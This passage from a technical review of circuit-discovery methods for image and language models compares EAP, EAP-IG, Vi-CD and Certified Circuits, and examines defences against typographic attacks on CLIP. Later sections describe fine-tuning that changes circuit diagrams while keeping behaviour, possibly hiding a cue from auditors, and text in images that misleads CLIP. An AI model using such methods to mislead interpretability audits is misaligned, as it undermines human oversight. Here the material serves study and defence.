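where ∇<sub>*v*</sub>*L* is the gradient of a loss *L* with respect to the input of *v*. Two forward passes give all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. The method then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. On two of three tasks, these matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC's edges did.

EAP has the saturation problem described earlier, because an edge scores zero wherever the gradient is zero. For the same reason, it can't use KL divergence as its loss. The divergence between the unaltered model and itself is zero, the minimum, so every gradient there is also zero.

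*Have Faith in Faithfulness* addresses this with a variant called EAP-IG, which borrows from integrated gradients. It runs the model on *m* blends of the two inputs and averages the gradients:

(*z′<sub>u</sub>* − *z<sub>u</sub>*) · (1/*m*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> ∇<sub>*v*</sub>*L*(blend *k*)

Five blends are enough in practice, and the improvement can be large. On a task of choosing between singular and plural verbs, EAP's circuits didn't work at all until they had 1,000 edges. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to an edge that is essential for the task, the one from the input to the first feed-forward block.

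EAP-IG was better than EAP at identifying roughly the 50 most important edges, but it did not consistently estimate the size of the real effects more accurately. On the name-completion task, neither method's circuits got much above 0.6 in faithfulness when the loss was based on the logit difference, while circuits chosen by real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

A third approach trains a switch for each edge to preserve the model's performance with as few edges as possible. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) used 32 high-end GPUs to do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) benchmarked methods for language models and found that gradient attribution and trained switches of this kind located circuits best.

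### Vi-CD's graph

The nodes in Vi-CD's graph are the image input, the attention heads, the feed-forward blocks and the class logits. ViT-B, one of the two models that Żukowska and colleagues studied, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, the same layout as GPT-2 small. If every head had its own incoming edges, the graph would have 11,611 edges. (The figure for GPT-2 small is higher because it counts three separate inputs to each head.)

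To reduce this number, Żukowska and colleagues give each layer a single attention-input node that receives signals for all 12 heads, while the heads still send their outputs separately. Counted the same way, this leaves 2,041 edges, about a sixth as many as before. The researchers say the change divides the number of edges by roughly the number of heads, but that is true only of edges into attention, which fall from 10,440 to 870.

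The model doesn't change, but the circuit shows less detail. An edge into the shared node can show that the attention in layer 8 uses the output of a head in layer 3, but not which of layer 8's heads use it. Each feed-forward block is also a single node, containing 3,072 units, so Vi-CD can't return individual units as CLA does. An edge between two blocks shows that information passes between them, but not what it represents. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by looking for the interpretable units within each edge.

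Each node also covers all the image patches together. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each attention head in a language model a separate node at each text position and adds edges between positions. A similar graph for images could show whether information moves from the patches containing a wheel to those containing the rest of the car, but it would be many times larger.

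### Photographs with the object removed

A researcher can create matching prompts for a language model by changing a single word, but an object in a photograph usually covers many patches, and blanking them out would produce a picture unlike anything in the training data. Żukowska and colleagues instead pair each photograph with the edited copy described earlier, in which background replaces the object. These ImageNet pairs come from *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025), a dataset meant to train classifiers to rely less on backgrounds.

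One model locates the object from a description that combines the class with a broader category, such as "a sorrel, a type of horse", and proposes up to three masks outlining it. An inpainting model then erases the area inside each mask and fills it with plausible surroundings. Six classifiers help choose between the results, favouring a cut-out object that clearly belongs to the class and a background that doesn't. The process discards any background that is at least 80% inpainted.

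On average, 91% of a mask's area falls inside the box that people drew around the object. This shows that the masks seldom extend into the background. It doesn't show that they cover the whole object, since a mask over half a zebra could score 100%. Nauen and colleagues acknowledge that masks can miss some objects when a picture contains several. Any zebra left in the copy reduces the difference between the two images, so Vi-CD could underestimate the importance of edges that carry information about zebras.

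### Deciding which edges to keep

Let *x* be the photograph and *x′* the inpainted copy. The switch *i<sub>uv</sub>* is 1 if the edge from *u* to *v* is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. If *r<sub>u</sub>* is what component *u* adds to the residual stream, then

input to *v* = Σ<sub>*u*</sub> [*i<sub>uv</sub>* × *r<sub>u</sub>*(*x*) + (1 − *i<sub>uv</sub>*) × *r<sub>u</sub>*(*x′*)]

Edges in the circuit therefore carry the signal from the photograph, and all other edges carry the signal from the copy. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses the same formula and adds that the first term must be what *u* computes during the current run, when some of its own inputs may already come from the copy. A stored value from the intact model could include information that never reached *u* through the circuit.

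Vi-CD removes edges one at a time, as ACDC does, but uses the logit of the target class instead of the KL divergence. If replacing an edge's signal lowers this logit by less than a threshold δ, Vi-CD removes the edge. (An appendix to the paper states this rule the wrong way round, which would keep the least important edges.)

Suppose that a small model has a stripes head, a grass head and a feed-forward block that reads both:

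block = max(0, stripes + grass − 2)

zebra logit = 0.1 × stripes + grass + 2 × block

On a photograph of a zebra, the stripes head gives 4 and the grass head gives 3, so the block gives 5 and the logit is 13.4. On the inpainted copy, stripes falls to 0 but grass stays at 3, so the block gives 1 and the logit is 5. With δ = 1, the search goes as follows:

| Edge tested | Logit before | Logit after | Decision |
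|---|---|---|---|
| Block → logit | 13.4 | 5.4 | Keep |
| Grass → logit | 13.4 | 13.4 | Remove |
| Stripes → logit | 13.4 | 13.0 | Remove |
| Grass → block | 13.0 | 13.0 | Remove |
| Stripes → block | 13.0 | 5.0 | Keep |
| Image → grass | 13.0 | 13.0 | Remove |
| Image → stripes | 13.0 | 5.0 | Keep |

The circuit is image → stripes → block → logit, and it preserves a logit of 13.0. The stripes head acts almost entirely through the block. A list of important components would have included both but would not have shown this connection.

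In the last test, the edge from the stripes head to the block is still in the circuit, but it carries 0 because the stripes head now receives the inpainted copy and detects no stripes. If this edge carried the stored value of 4, the logit would stay at 13.0, and Vi-CD would wrongly remove the edge from the image to the stripes head.

The threshold limits the loss from each removal but not the total loss. Removing 1,800 edges, each lowering the logit by just under 0.05, could lower it by almost 90 in total. For ViT-B, Żukowska and colleagues therefore chose the threshold for each class by checking the finished circuit, aiming for the fewest edges that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance. The thresholds ranged from about 0.02 to 0.07.

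### Results on ViT-B and OpenCLIP

Żukowska and colleagues tested Vi-CD on a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels and on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. For each class, they used 128 photographs that the model classified correctly. They compared Vi-CD with EAP, EAP-IG and random removal on the same graph, and measured how often each circuit still recognised its class.

In ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits were almost perfectly accurate with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total. EAP-IG needed roughly ten times as many edges to reach similar accuracy, and averaging over 3, 5 or 10 blends made little difference. EAP was barely better than random removal. The results for OpenCLIP followed the same pattern. Accuracy on the target class doesn't measure false alarms. The paper also lists thresholds for only 20 classes, nine of them dog breeds, although its text refers to every ImageNet class.

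The gap between Vi-CD and EAP-IG is larger than the language-model results would suggest. On several language-model tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were about as faithful as circuits chosen by measured patching scores, or more faithful. But those scores came from patching each edge separately in the intact model. Vi-CD measures each edge after removing others, so it can detect when an edge becomes essential because its backup has been removed. Ranking ViT-B's edges by separate patching would show how much of Vi-CD's advantage comes from measuring edges after others are removed and how much from avoiding gradients.

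Żukowska and colleagues also didn't compare Vi-CD with the strongest alternatives, such as the correction for noisy gradients from the residual replacement study, or RelP, which Arora and colleagues used to find small circuits of units. RelP also works for edges between heads and blocks in Llama 3.1. Either of these methods, or trained switches, might have narrowed the gap.

Related classes had more similar circuits. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for the Pembroke corgi shared many more edges with the circuit for the Cardigan corgi than with those for revolvers or tench, a kind of fish. The revolver circuit was most similar to the circuits for rifles and assault rifles. This suggests that the model processes related classes in similar ways, but overlap doesn't show that one circuit would work for another's task. In GPT-2 small, a circuit for naming a thing's category and a circuit for naming a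 capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Running the Pembroke circuit on pictures of Cardigans would test more directly whether it works for both breeds.

Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits of two classes, and the merged circuit could tell those classes apart without further training. They also traced circuits for telling two classes apart, and most of the edges in these had appeared in the circuits for both classes. So a large part of a class circuit may do general image processing. But they counted an edge as belonging to a class if it appeared in any of several runs, which makes shared edges more likely.

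### What inpainting leaves out

In the zebra example, setting the grass head to zero in the full model would lower the logit from 13.4 to 4.4, a larger drop than removing the zebra from the photograph caused. Vi-CD still removed every edge to and from the grass head, because both images contained grass and replacing one grass signal with the other changed nothing.

This is deliberate, because Żukowska and colleagues want circuits for objects rather than for the scenes around them. Inpainting avoids a problem with CLA, which may return road units if all the example cars are on roads. But it also means that a circuit without background cues is no evidence that the model ignores them. A wolf circuit found by Vi-CD could omit snow even if the model relied on it heavily. Nauen and colleagues used Corner-Cases, an existing dataset that places cut-out objects on different backgrounds, to test a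 ViT-B trained on ImageNet. When the objects were large and centred, the model recognised 64.7% of them against their own backgrounds but only 46.3% against random ones.

The background also helps the circuit pass its accuracy test. Every removed edge still carries a signal from the inpainted copy, including its grass, so the circuit is sufficient only when the rest of the network receives the right background. To test whether a model relies on snow, a researcher could reverse the pairs by keeping the wolf and changing the scene behind it. Signals on edges that carry information about the scene would then differ between the two images, while most edges specific to the wolf would drop out of the circuit.

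The separation isn't perfect either way. Attention mixes information between patches, so even unedited background patches have somewhat different activations in the two runs. Inpainting also adds new grass or sky where it removes the zebra. The choice of masks may matter too, because selection with the six classifiers favours backgrounds with little evidence for the class. A larger mask that also covers a telltale shadow or reflection may therefore be chosen, and that cue would then count as part of the object.

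### The cost in computation and images

Vi-CD has to patch every edge at least once. For ViT-B, this means about 2,000 forward passes for each of 128 photographs, or roughly 260,000 per class. EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass per photograph. The difference grows with model size. ViT-L, with 24 layers of 16 heads, has 10,225 edges by the same count, and each pass takes longer.

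Gradients could reduce the number of edges to patch. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* recommends running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which worked better than EAP alone on the one task tested. In ViT-B, where EAP was close to random, starting with EAP would probably discard edges that matter, so EAP-IG would be a safer first step. Another option is to patch only the edges whose estimates look unreliable. Zhang and Wang flag a component when the second-order correction to its score is large compared with the score itself, because curvature may then make the actual effect differ from the score in size or even sign. They tested this on components of language models, not on edges in vision models.

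Vi-CD also needs more data than the methods that work from a few examples. Żukowska and colleagues used 128 pairs, partly because smaller sets gave less consistent circuits between runs. CLA used 25 images for each concept in CatFish, Andrade and Konkle found four per class sufficient, and Kwon and colleagues traced circuits from a single image.

Making the pairs takes little computation. At the speed Nauen and colleagues report for their faster inpainting model, one GPU could process 128 photographs in about a minute and a half. The greater restriction is that software must be able to find the concept by name and cut it out. This works for a zebra, but a striped texture, a viewing angle or an indoor setting would need a different kind of edit. For CLA, a researcher could just collect photographs that share the property.

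## How much a circuit depends on the chosen examples

Every method that traces a circuit from examples uses a few images to represent a whole concept. If some of those images are odd, a different choice could give a different circuit. If they all share a background or a pose, repeating the search on similar images may return the same irrelevant units every time. A circuit can therefore be wrong even if it stays the same across sets of images, though one that changes with every new set is weak evidence about how the network works.

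### How much circuits change

Rajaram and colleagues found that CLA's circuits change little with the circuit width, but they kept the images fixed in that check. Żukowska and colleagues varied the images for vision transformers. They ran Vi-CD 20 times per class, each time on a different sample of 128 photographs, and found overlaps of 0.6 to 0.8 between circuits for the same class. At those overlaps, two circuits of 200 edges share 150 to 178 edges, while two random sets of that size would share only about 20. About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of a class's runs. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

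Language models show similar variation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with edge attribution patching and its variants. They varied the prompts in three ways and averaged the results over models and tasks:

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
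|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generating new prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is odd because a fresh set of the same size should vary about as much as a resampled one. Many of these circuits also reproduce the model's answers poorly (last column), so some of the instability may come from circuits that don't explain the model well.

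Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Most of Żukowska and colleagues' circuits would not meet this standard, though the comparison is loose because they used fresh samples instead of resampling.

### Estimation noise

The variation may arise because a few images give only a rough estimate of how much each edge matters. Méloux and colleagues used patching to measure the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Estimating the effects with gradients added more noise, and the standard deviation then often exceeded the mean.

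Averaging reduces this noise, but what remains can still change which units rank highest. Suppose that two units have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.95, that each score has a standard deviation of 0.5 across images, and that only the better unit belongs in the circuit. With 25 images, the worse unit scores higher about 36% of the time. With 128 images, this falls to 21%, and with 2,500 it almost never happens. A layer with many units near the cut-off will therefore give a somewhat different circuit for each new set of images, even though the scores hardly change.

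If noise causes the variation between runs, using more photographs should increase their overlap. In Vi-CD, the overlap rose steadily as Żukowska and colleagues increased the number of photographs from 8 to 128, so at least part of the variation is noise.

### Redundancy in the network

Żukowska and colleagues favour a different explanation: a network contains several partly overlapping subgraphs that can perform the same function. Suppose that ten edges each add 1 to a class's logit, and that the network predicts the class whenever the total is at least 5. Any five of the edges then form a sufficient circuit. This gives 252 possible circuits, some pairs of which share no edges, and adding more photographs would not show which circuit is the real one.

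In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for such alternatives. They trained switches on GPT-2's edges to find a circuit for the name-completion task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. Both circuits chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289. They shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%, compared with about 46 expected by chance. Across 20 runs of the search, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, there must be different sets of edges that add up to nearly the same output, much as in the ten-edge example.

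They conclude that the alternatives are all active in normal operation, but their own figures complicate this. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the two circuits were independent routes to the answer, the second should have kept working. Either the second circuit cannot work without the 96 edges it shares with the first, or it works only when the rest of the network is inactive. In the latter case, the search has found something the network can do but may not normally do.

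The number of alternatives also depends on how much of the model's behaviour a circuit has to preserve. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with another method that also trains switches. The lowest overlap between runs was 0.06 when the circuit only had to choose the right one of two names, which is a lenient test, and 0.34 when it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

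*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of redundancy. The researchers used ACDC to trace 75 circuits in five language models for a task of copying a word from earlier in the prompt, with rare words in some prompts and common words in others. The circuits for rare words were larger and contained different edges. However, edges found only with one group of words also helped on the others, which is evidence against the models processing rare words separately. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

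As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to use different components for two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. A flaw in the tests is therefore unlikely to explain why they found no separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select.

Noise and redundancy probably work together, because a small difference between the images can determine which of two interchangeable edges ACDC or Vi-CD keeps. That choice affects which later edges the circuit needs. Chen and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by changing only the order in which ACDC tests the attention heads within each layer. The resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, and 608 appeared in at least one.

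For vision transformers, a useful next test would be to run only the edges that Vi-CD finds almost every time. If the model still recognised the class, the variable edges would mostly be interchangeable extras. The variation also makes concepts harder to compare. If two circuits for "zebra" from different examples overlap by only 0.7, an overlap of 0.6 between "zebra" and "horse" is little evidence of how differently the network processes them.

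### How Certified Circuits works

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to keep only the components that do not depend on a few particular images. Their method can be added to any existing way of tracing circuits:

1. Make a random subset of the example images by deleting each image with probability *p*<sub>del</sub>.
2. Trace a circuit from the remaining images.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is in the circuit.
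4. Certify a component as in the circuit if its inclusion rate is reliably above a threshold τ, and as out if its exclusion rate is. Otherwise, abstain.

The final circuit contains only the components certified as in. Suppose that the images show crocodiles and that τ is 0.95. The counts might look like this:

| Unit | Votes out of 1,000 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Teeth | 998 | In |
| Bird | 620 | Abstain |
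| Keyboard | 3 | Out |

The bird unit enters the circuit only when the subset includes enough photographs that contain birds. Ordinary tracing might keep this unit, but certification leaves it out. A count barely above 950 would not be enough for certification, because the method allows for chance in the sampling and for the large number of units it tests.

The guarantee covers a limited number of edits to the image set, where an edit means adding, removing or replacing one image. This number, the certified radius, is

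*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*<sub>del</sub>⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The formula follows from a short argument. Suppose that someone replaces *r* images. With probability *p*<sub>del</sub><sup>*r*</sup>, a random subset leaves out all the replaced images, so the edits make no difference to it. The edits can therefore change a unit's inclusion rate by at most 1 − *p*<sub>del</sub><sup>*r*</sup>. A unit that started above τ will keep its majority if

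τ − (1 − *p*<sub>del</sub><sup>*r*</sup>) ≥ 0.5

and solving this for *r* gives the formula.

For vision, Anani and colleagues use τ = 0.95 and *p*<sub>del</sub> = 0.6. The formula gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so *r* = 1. One edit can lower an inclusion rate of 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, which is still a majority, but two could lower it to 0.31. Deleting more images increases the radius but leaves less to trace a circuit from. With τ = 0.95 and 50 images:

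| Deletion probability | Certified radius | Images left on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 59 | 0.5 |

With 50 images per class, the circuits became clearly less accurate at radii of 11 and 59. With 1,000 images, even circuits with a radius of 59 did better than uncertified ones.

A large radius can also mean little. For two language tasks, Anani and colleagues set the deletion probability to 0.99 with only 100 prompts. A subset then contains one prompt on average. More than a third of subsets contain none, so their votes carry no information about the task.

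### What the certificate guarantees

Anani and colleagues state that every certified decision stays the same after up to *r* edits. Their proof shows only that a unit certified as in the circuit still has a majority of the votes after those edits, but certification requires more than 95%.

Suppose the tracing method always includes a certain unit unless one odd photograph is present. In a set without that photograph, the unit gets every vote. If someone swaps the photograph in, 40% of the subsets will contain it, and the unit's share of the votes will fall to 60%. The method will then abstain, so a single edit will have removed a certified unit from the circuit. An edit can also certify a unit on which the method had abstained. The guarantee is still useful, because no certified unit can go from near-unanimous support to a minority, but an edit can still change which units are in the circuit.

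Certification also can't detect a cue that all the images share. If every photograph of a wolf has snow in it, so does every image in every random subset, and a snow unit could get all 1,000 votes. It does remove cues that appear in only some of the images. For the class "digital watch", many of the units it dropped respond to hands and wrists.

The extra computation is small because each image's scores don't depend on the other images in the subset, so the method calculates them once and reuses them. For ResNet-101, tracing 1,000 circuits this way took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1 second for a single circuit and about 17 minutes without reuse. CLA's scores are also averages over images, so the same shortcut should work there. With 100 car photographs, each subset would contain about 40.

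### Results on ResNet-101

Anani and colleagues traced circuits for 100 ImageNet classes from 50 images each. Their base method scores the 3,840 channels at the ends of ResNet-101's four main stages by relevance and keeps the highest-scoring fraction in each stage. To test a circuit, they set the rest of these 3,840 channels to zero and measured how often the network recognised the class.

Four further datasets test whether the circuits work on unfamiliar images. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs selected because they fool classifiers, OOD-CV shows objects in unusual settings and poses, and ImageNet-C contains degraded images, in this case blurred ones. ImageNet-O contains objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

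| Test images | Accuracy, full network | Accuracy, uncertified circuits | Accuracy, certified circuits | Channels kept, uncertified | Channels kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 40% | 34% |
| OOD-CV | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-C | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 70% | 42% |
| ImageNet-O | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 70% | 42% |

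The certified circuits are smaller and score higher on every dataset. They are still large, with about a third of the channels, while CLA's car circuit has 15 units. Each accuracy is the best its method reached at any circuit size, so the size differs between datasets. The ImageNet row uses the same images for tracing and testing, so it is a weak test of how well the circuits generalise.

To check whether the improvement comes only from combining many circuits, the researchers also tried keeping every channel that appeared in more than half of the 1,000 circuits. This did better than a single circuit but much worse than certification, so the strict threshold matters. Repeating the procedure with different random subsets gave almost the same circuits (average overlap 0.973). This shows that 1,000 subsets are enough, but all the runs used the same 50 images.

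In a harder test, the researchers traced the circuits again from the unfamiliar datasets. Certified circuits generally matched their ImageNet versions better than uncertified ones did, except on ImageNet-O, where both varied widely. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, certification raised the best accuracy by at most about two percentage points. The large improvements may therefore be specific to ResNets or to how the researchers scored ResNet channels.

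### What target-class accuracy rewards

The full network recognises 7% of ImageNet-A images, while a circuit with about a third of its channels recognises 94%. This gap should raise suspicion, because a circuit that explains the network should reproduce its mistakes as well as its successes.

The explanation probably lies in the scoring. Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on images of its own class. The crocodile circuit sees only crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. Removing channels can push a network in that direction, because the removed channels may include those that support rival classes. Suppose that the crocodile circuit leaves the crocodile logit unchanged and lowers the lizard logit by 6:

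| Picture | Crocodile and lizard logits, full network | Answer | Crocodile and lizard logits, circuit only | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile from an odd angle | 4 and 6 | Lizard | 4 and 0 | Crocodile |
| Lizard | 3 and 8 | Lizard | 3 and 2 | Crocodile |

On the crocodile picture alone, the circuit seems to have corrected the network. The lizard picture shows that it has only stopped considering lizards.

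Anani and colleagues report no false-positive rate, so their results can't show exactly how often this happens, but those on ImageNet-O give a strong hint. They describe its images as showing objects outside the 1,000 classes, so every answer the network can give is wrong. If so, an accuracy of 0.98 would mean that the circuits almost always name their own class when it isn't in the picture. The researchers present this as good generalisation, but by their description of the dataset it is closer to a false-positive rate.

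They also suggest that the scores are high because the removed channels respond to misleading cues. This could be partly true, and the pictures of hands and wrists support it. On the same test, certified circuits favour their class more strongly than uncertified circuits do, with fewer channels. The test doesn't show whether they do so by detecting the class better or by suppressing competing classes more.

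Running each circuit on images of the other 99 classes would help settle this. Andrade and Konkle's measure for AlexNet, which subtracts false alarms from correct answers, would then give a fairer score. A more direct test of faithfulness would compare the circuit's answer with the full network's on every image, whether or not that answer is correct. Vi-CD's merged circuits already passed a fairer test, since they had to tell two classes apart, which a circuit that always gave the same answer could not do.

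### Certifying a fixed circuit against changes to the image

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* can guarantee that a given circuit still agrees with the network when the image changes slightly. A circuit is input-robust if its outputs stay within a tolerance δ of the network's outputs for every image within a small distance of the examples. Testing sampled images can't establish this because there are infinitely many images within that distance.

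The researchers join the full network to a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same image. They then use a verifier, a program that proves mathematical statements about neural networks, to search for any allowed image on which the two outputs differ by more than δ. If it proves that no such image exists, the circuit is certified. A similar test lets the components outside the circuit take any values they could have over a range of images, instead of fixing them at zero or an average.

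This standard is stricter than target-class accuracy because the circuit has to match the network's outputs, including its mistakes. A circuit that suppressed rival classes would fail if it changed their logits by more than δ. But Anani and colleagues point out that exact verification limits the approach to small models and simple datasets, such as handwritten digits and traffic signs.

Even perfect agreement doesn't make a circuit unique. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example with two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each 0 or 1. The network combines six components with exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

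| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| *v*<sub>1</sub> | *x*<sub>2</sub> |
| *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>3</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub> |
| *v*<sub>4</sub> and *v*<sub>5</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub> XOR *x*<sub>2</sub> |
| *v*<sub>6</sub> | 0 |

The duplicates cancel, so the network's output is always *x*<sub>2</sub>. The component *v*<sub>1</sub> gives this output by itself. The components *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>4</sub> together also give it, because the two copies of *x*<sub>1</sub> cancel. The two circuits share no components, but both match the network on every input.

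A search that removes one component at a time can also stop at the circuit *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>3</sub>, because removing any one of them changes the output, even though removing *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>3</sub> together does not. A circuit can therefore contain unnecessary components even if each one looks essential when tested alone.

### Altering a model to change its circuit diagram

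Someone can influence a circuit by changing the network as well as by choosing the examples. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) fine-tuned image classifiers to alter the diagrams that Hamblin and colleagues' pruning method produces, while keeping the classifiers' behaviour almost the same.

Their first attack targets the pictures that people use to interpret units. It trains a layer's units to respond very strongly to a few chosen images and anything close to them. In AlexNet, this changed both the synthetic visualisations and the top photographs for a whole layer, so that many units appeared to detect the same thing. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But the circuits largely survived. In the example they examined closely, at least half of the channels shown in each earlier layer remained, and pruning the network to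 30% of its parameters restored the traced unit's original visualisation.

Nanfack and colleagues then attacked the circuits directly. Their training objective penalises the network whenever a connection that originally had a high attribution score still outranks one that originally had a low score. Other terms preserve the network's outputs and the traced unit's visualisation. In AlexNet, the resulting circuit diagrams had mostly different channels in the earlier layers, while accuracy stayed about the same. They attacked ten units in each of three layers, one unit at a time, and also tested ResNet-50. Attacking many circuits at once without losing accuracy was harder.

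They conclude that circuit explanations are neither unique nor stable. But the new diagrams may still be accurate, because fine-tuning changed the weights and may have changed how the network computes the unit. When circuits kept more than half of the parameters, those pruned from the altered network matched the original unit's activations about as well as those pruned from the original network. This suggests that the new diagrams describe a real alternative way of producing the same behaviour.

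The attack would be more worrying if it could hide a connection that the network still uses. For example, a developer might want to remove snow from the diagram of a wolf detector without making the detector less dependent on snow. Nanfack and colleagues did not test whether the attack can do this. An auditor could check for such a hidden connection without using attribution scores, by editing the snow out of photographs and seeing whether the prediction changes.

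## Editing a model through its circuits

Researchers can test whether a network uses a cue by editing a photograph. Editing the network itself can also show which part carries the cue, and may stop the network from using it. Researchers have tried such edits most often on typographic attacks, in which text placed in an image makes a model such as CLIP name the text instead of the object. For example, CLIP may classify an apple as an iPod if someone tapes a label reading "iPod" to it.

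### Why CLIP reads text in images

CLIP learned from web pictures and their captions to score each picture's own caption higher than the captions of other pictures. Many web pictures contain words that also appear in their captions, such as the brand name on a product, so reading helps the model find the match. The training includes no signal for when to ignore text in a picture.

The weakness is common. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

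In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where CLIP picks up text written in an image. CLIP compares a summary token with the captions, so they trained two simple classifiers on that token's state after each layer, one to name the object in the picture and one to name the written word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the first half, then rose sharply and passed 99% by the last layer.

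### Removing a text circuit from CLIP

Rajaram and colleagues used CLA to protect CLIP in a made-up scenario where it labels traffic lights as red or green. They collected three types of image: photographs of traffic lights, ImageNet pictures with "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" written on them, and photographs of traffic lights with the wrong colour written on them. They used 50 images to find the circuit and 100 of each type to test it. The ImageNet pictures are the natural concept examples for a text circuit because the text is all they have in common.

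Circuit pruning removed the circuit by setting its units to zero. The experiments covered three layers and a range of circuit widths. In the best case, pruning 6% of the edges in layer 3 raised accuracy on the attacked photographs from 3% to 87%.

The task has two answers, so guessing would score 50%. A score of 3% means CLIP followed the text almost every time. An edit that left CLIP unable to recognise either text or colours would still raise accuracy to about 50%, so only the further rise to 87% is evidence that CLIP still recognises the colour of the lights. If it recognised the colour in some photographs and guessed in the rest, it would have to recognise about 74% of them to score 87%.

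Even this assumes that CLIP ignores the text after the edit. The text always names the wrong colour, so a model that output the opposite of the written colour would score highly without using the light's colour. Testing the edited model on photographs with the correct colour written on them would show whether this happens.

Rajaram and colleagues call their edits "minimally destructive" but don't report accuracy on ordinary images, although their dataset includes traffic lights without text. The edits could do considerable damage, because if the 6% includes only edges between two circuit units, the circuit contains about a quarter of the units in each layer (0.245 × 0.245 ≈ 0.06). The examples repeat the same two phrases, so the circuit may detect those phrases instead of text in general.

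### Deleting units described as text detectors

Rajaram and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier defence based on MILAN, a system that describes units in short phrases. They say that defence ablated every unit that appears to recognise text, but the original experiment, in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), ablated far fewer units and did not use CLIP.

The researchers trained a small convolutional network, ResNet18, on ten ImageNet classes. Half of the training pictures had the correct class name written in a corner, which encouraged the network to rely on text. The test pictures had random names, most of them wrong. The network scored 58.8% on these, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text.

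Of the 1,024 units the researchers examined, 300 had descriptions containing "text", "word" or "letter". They ranked these 300 by their importance to the network's performance on ordinary pictures and deleted the least important first. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points, less than half of the drop the text had caused. When they ranked all the units this way, deletion raised accuracy by less than one point. The descriptions therefore helped to find units that caused errors.

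CLA may have an advantage here because its score also accounts for what a unit affects. But the gains of 4.9 and 84 points don't show which method is better. The networks differ, one task has ten possible answers and the other has two, and text caused far fewer errors in ResNet18 to begin with.

### Switching off attention heads

Hufe and colleagues edit attention heads, the only components that can carry a word from the image patches to the summary token. Their method, Dyslexify, works as follows:

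1. Add text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, measure how much of the summary token's attention to the patches falls on the text.
2. Rank the heads by this share.
3. Going down the list, set each head's contribution to the summary token to zero. Keep the change only if accuracy on attacked images rises.
4. Stop when accuracy on ordinary images would fall by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have not helped.

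In the smallest of five CLIP models, the method switched off 8 of 144 attention heads. Accuracy on ImageNet pictures with misleading text rose from 46.9% to 66.8%, while accuracy on ordinary ones went from 74.4% to 75.0%. The method also worked on a CLIP model that diagnoses skin lesions. On one dataset, misleading text lowered that model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the edit raised it back to 81.4%. Hufe and colleagues call the heads a circuit, but they don't trace connections between them.

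Later work changed how to choose the heads. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues sample random directions in each head's output and score how much each patch pushes the output in each direction. The score for patch *j* is

*A<sub>j</sub>* × (*V<sub>j</sub>* − *F*)

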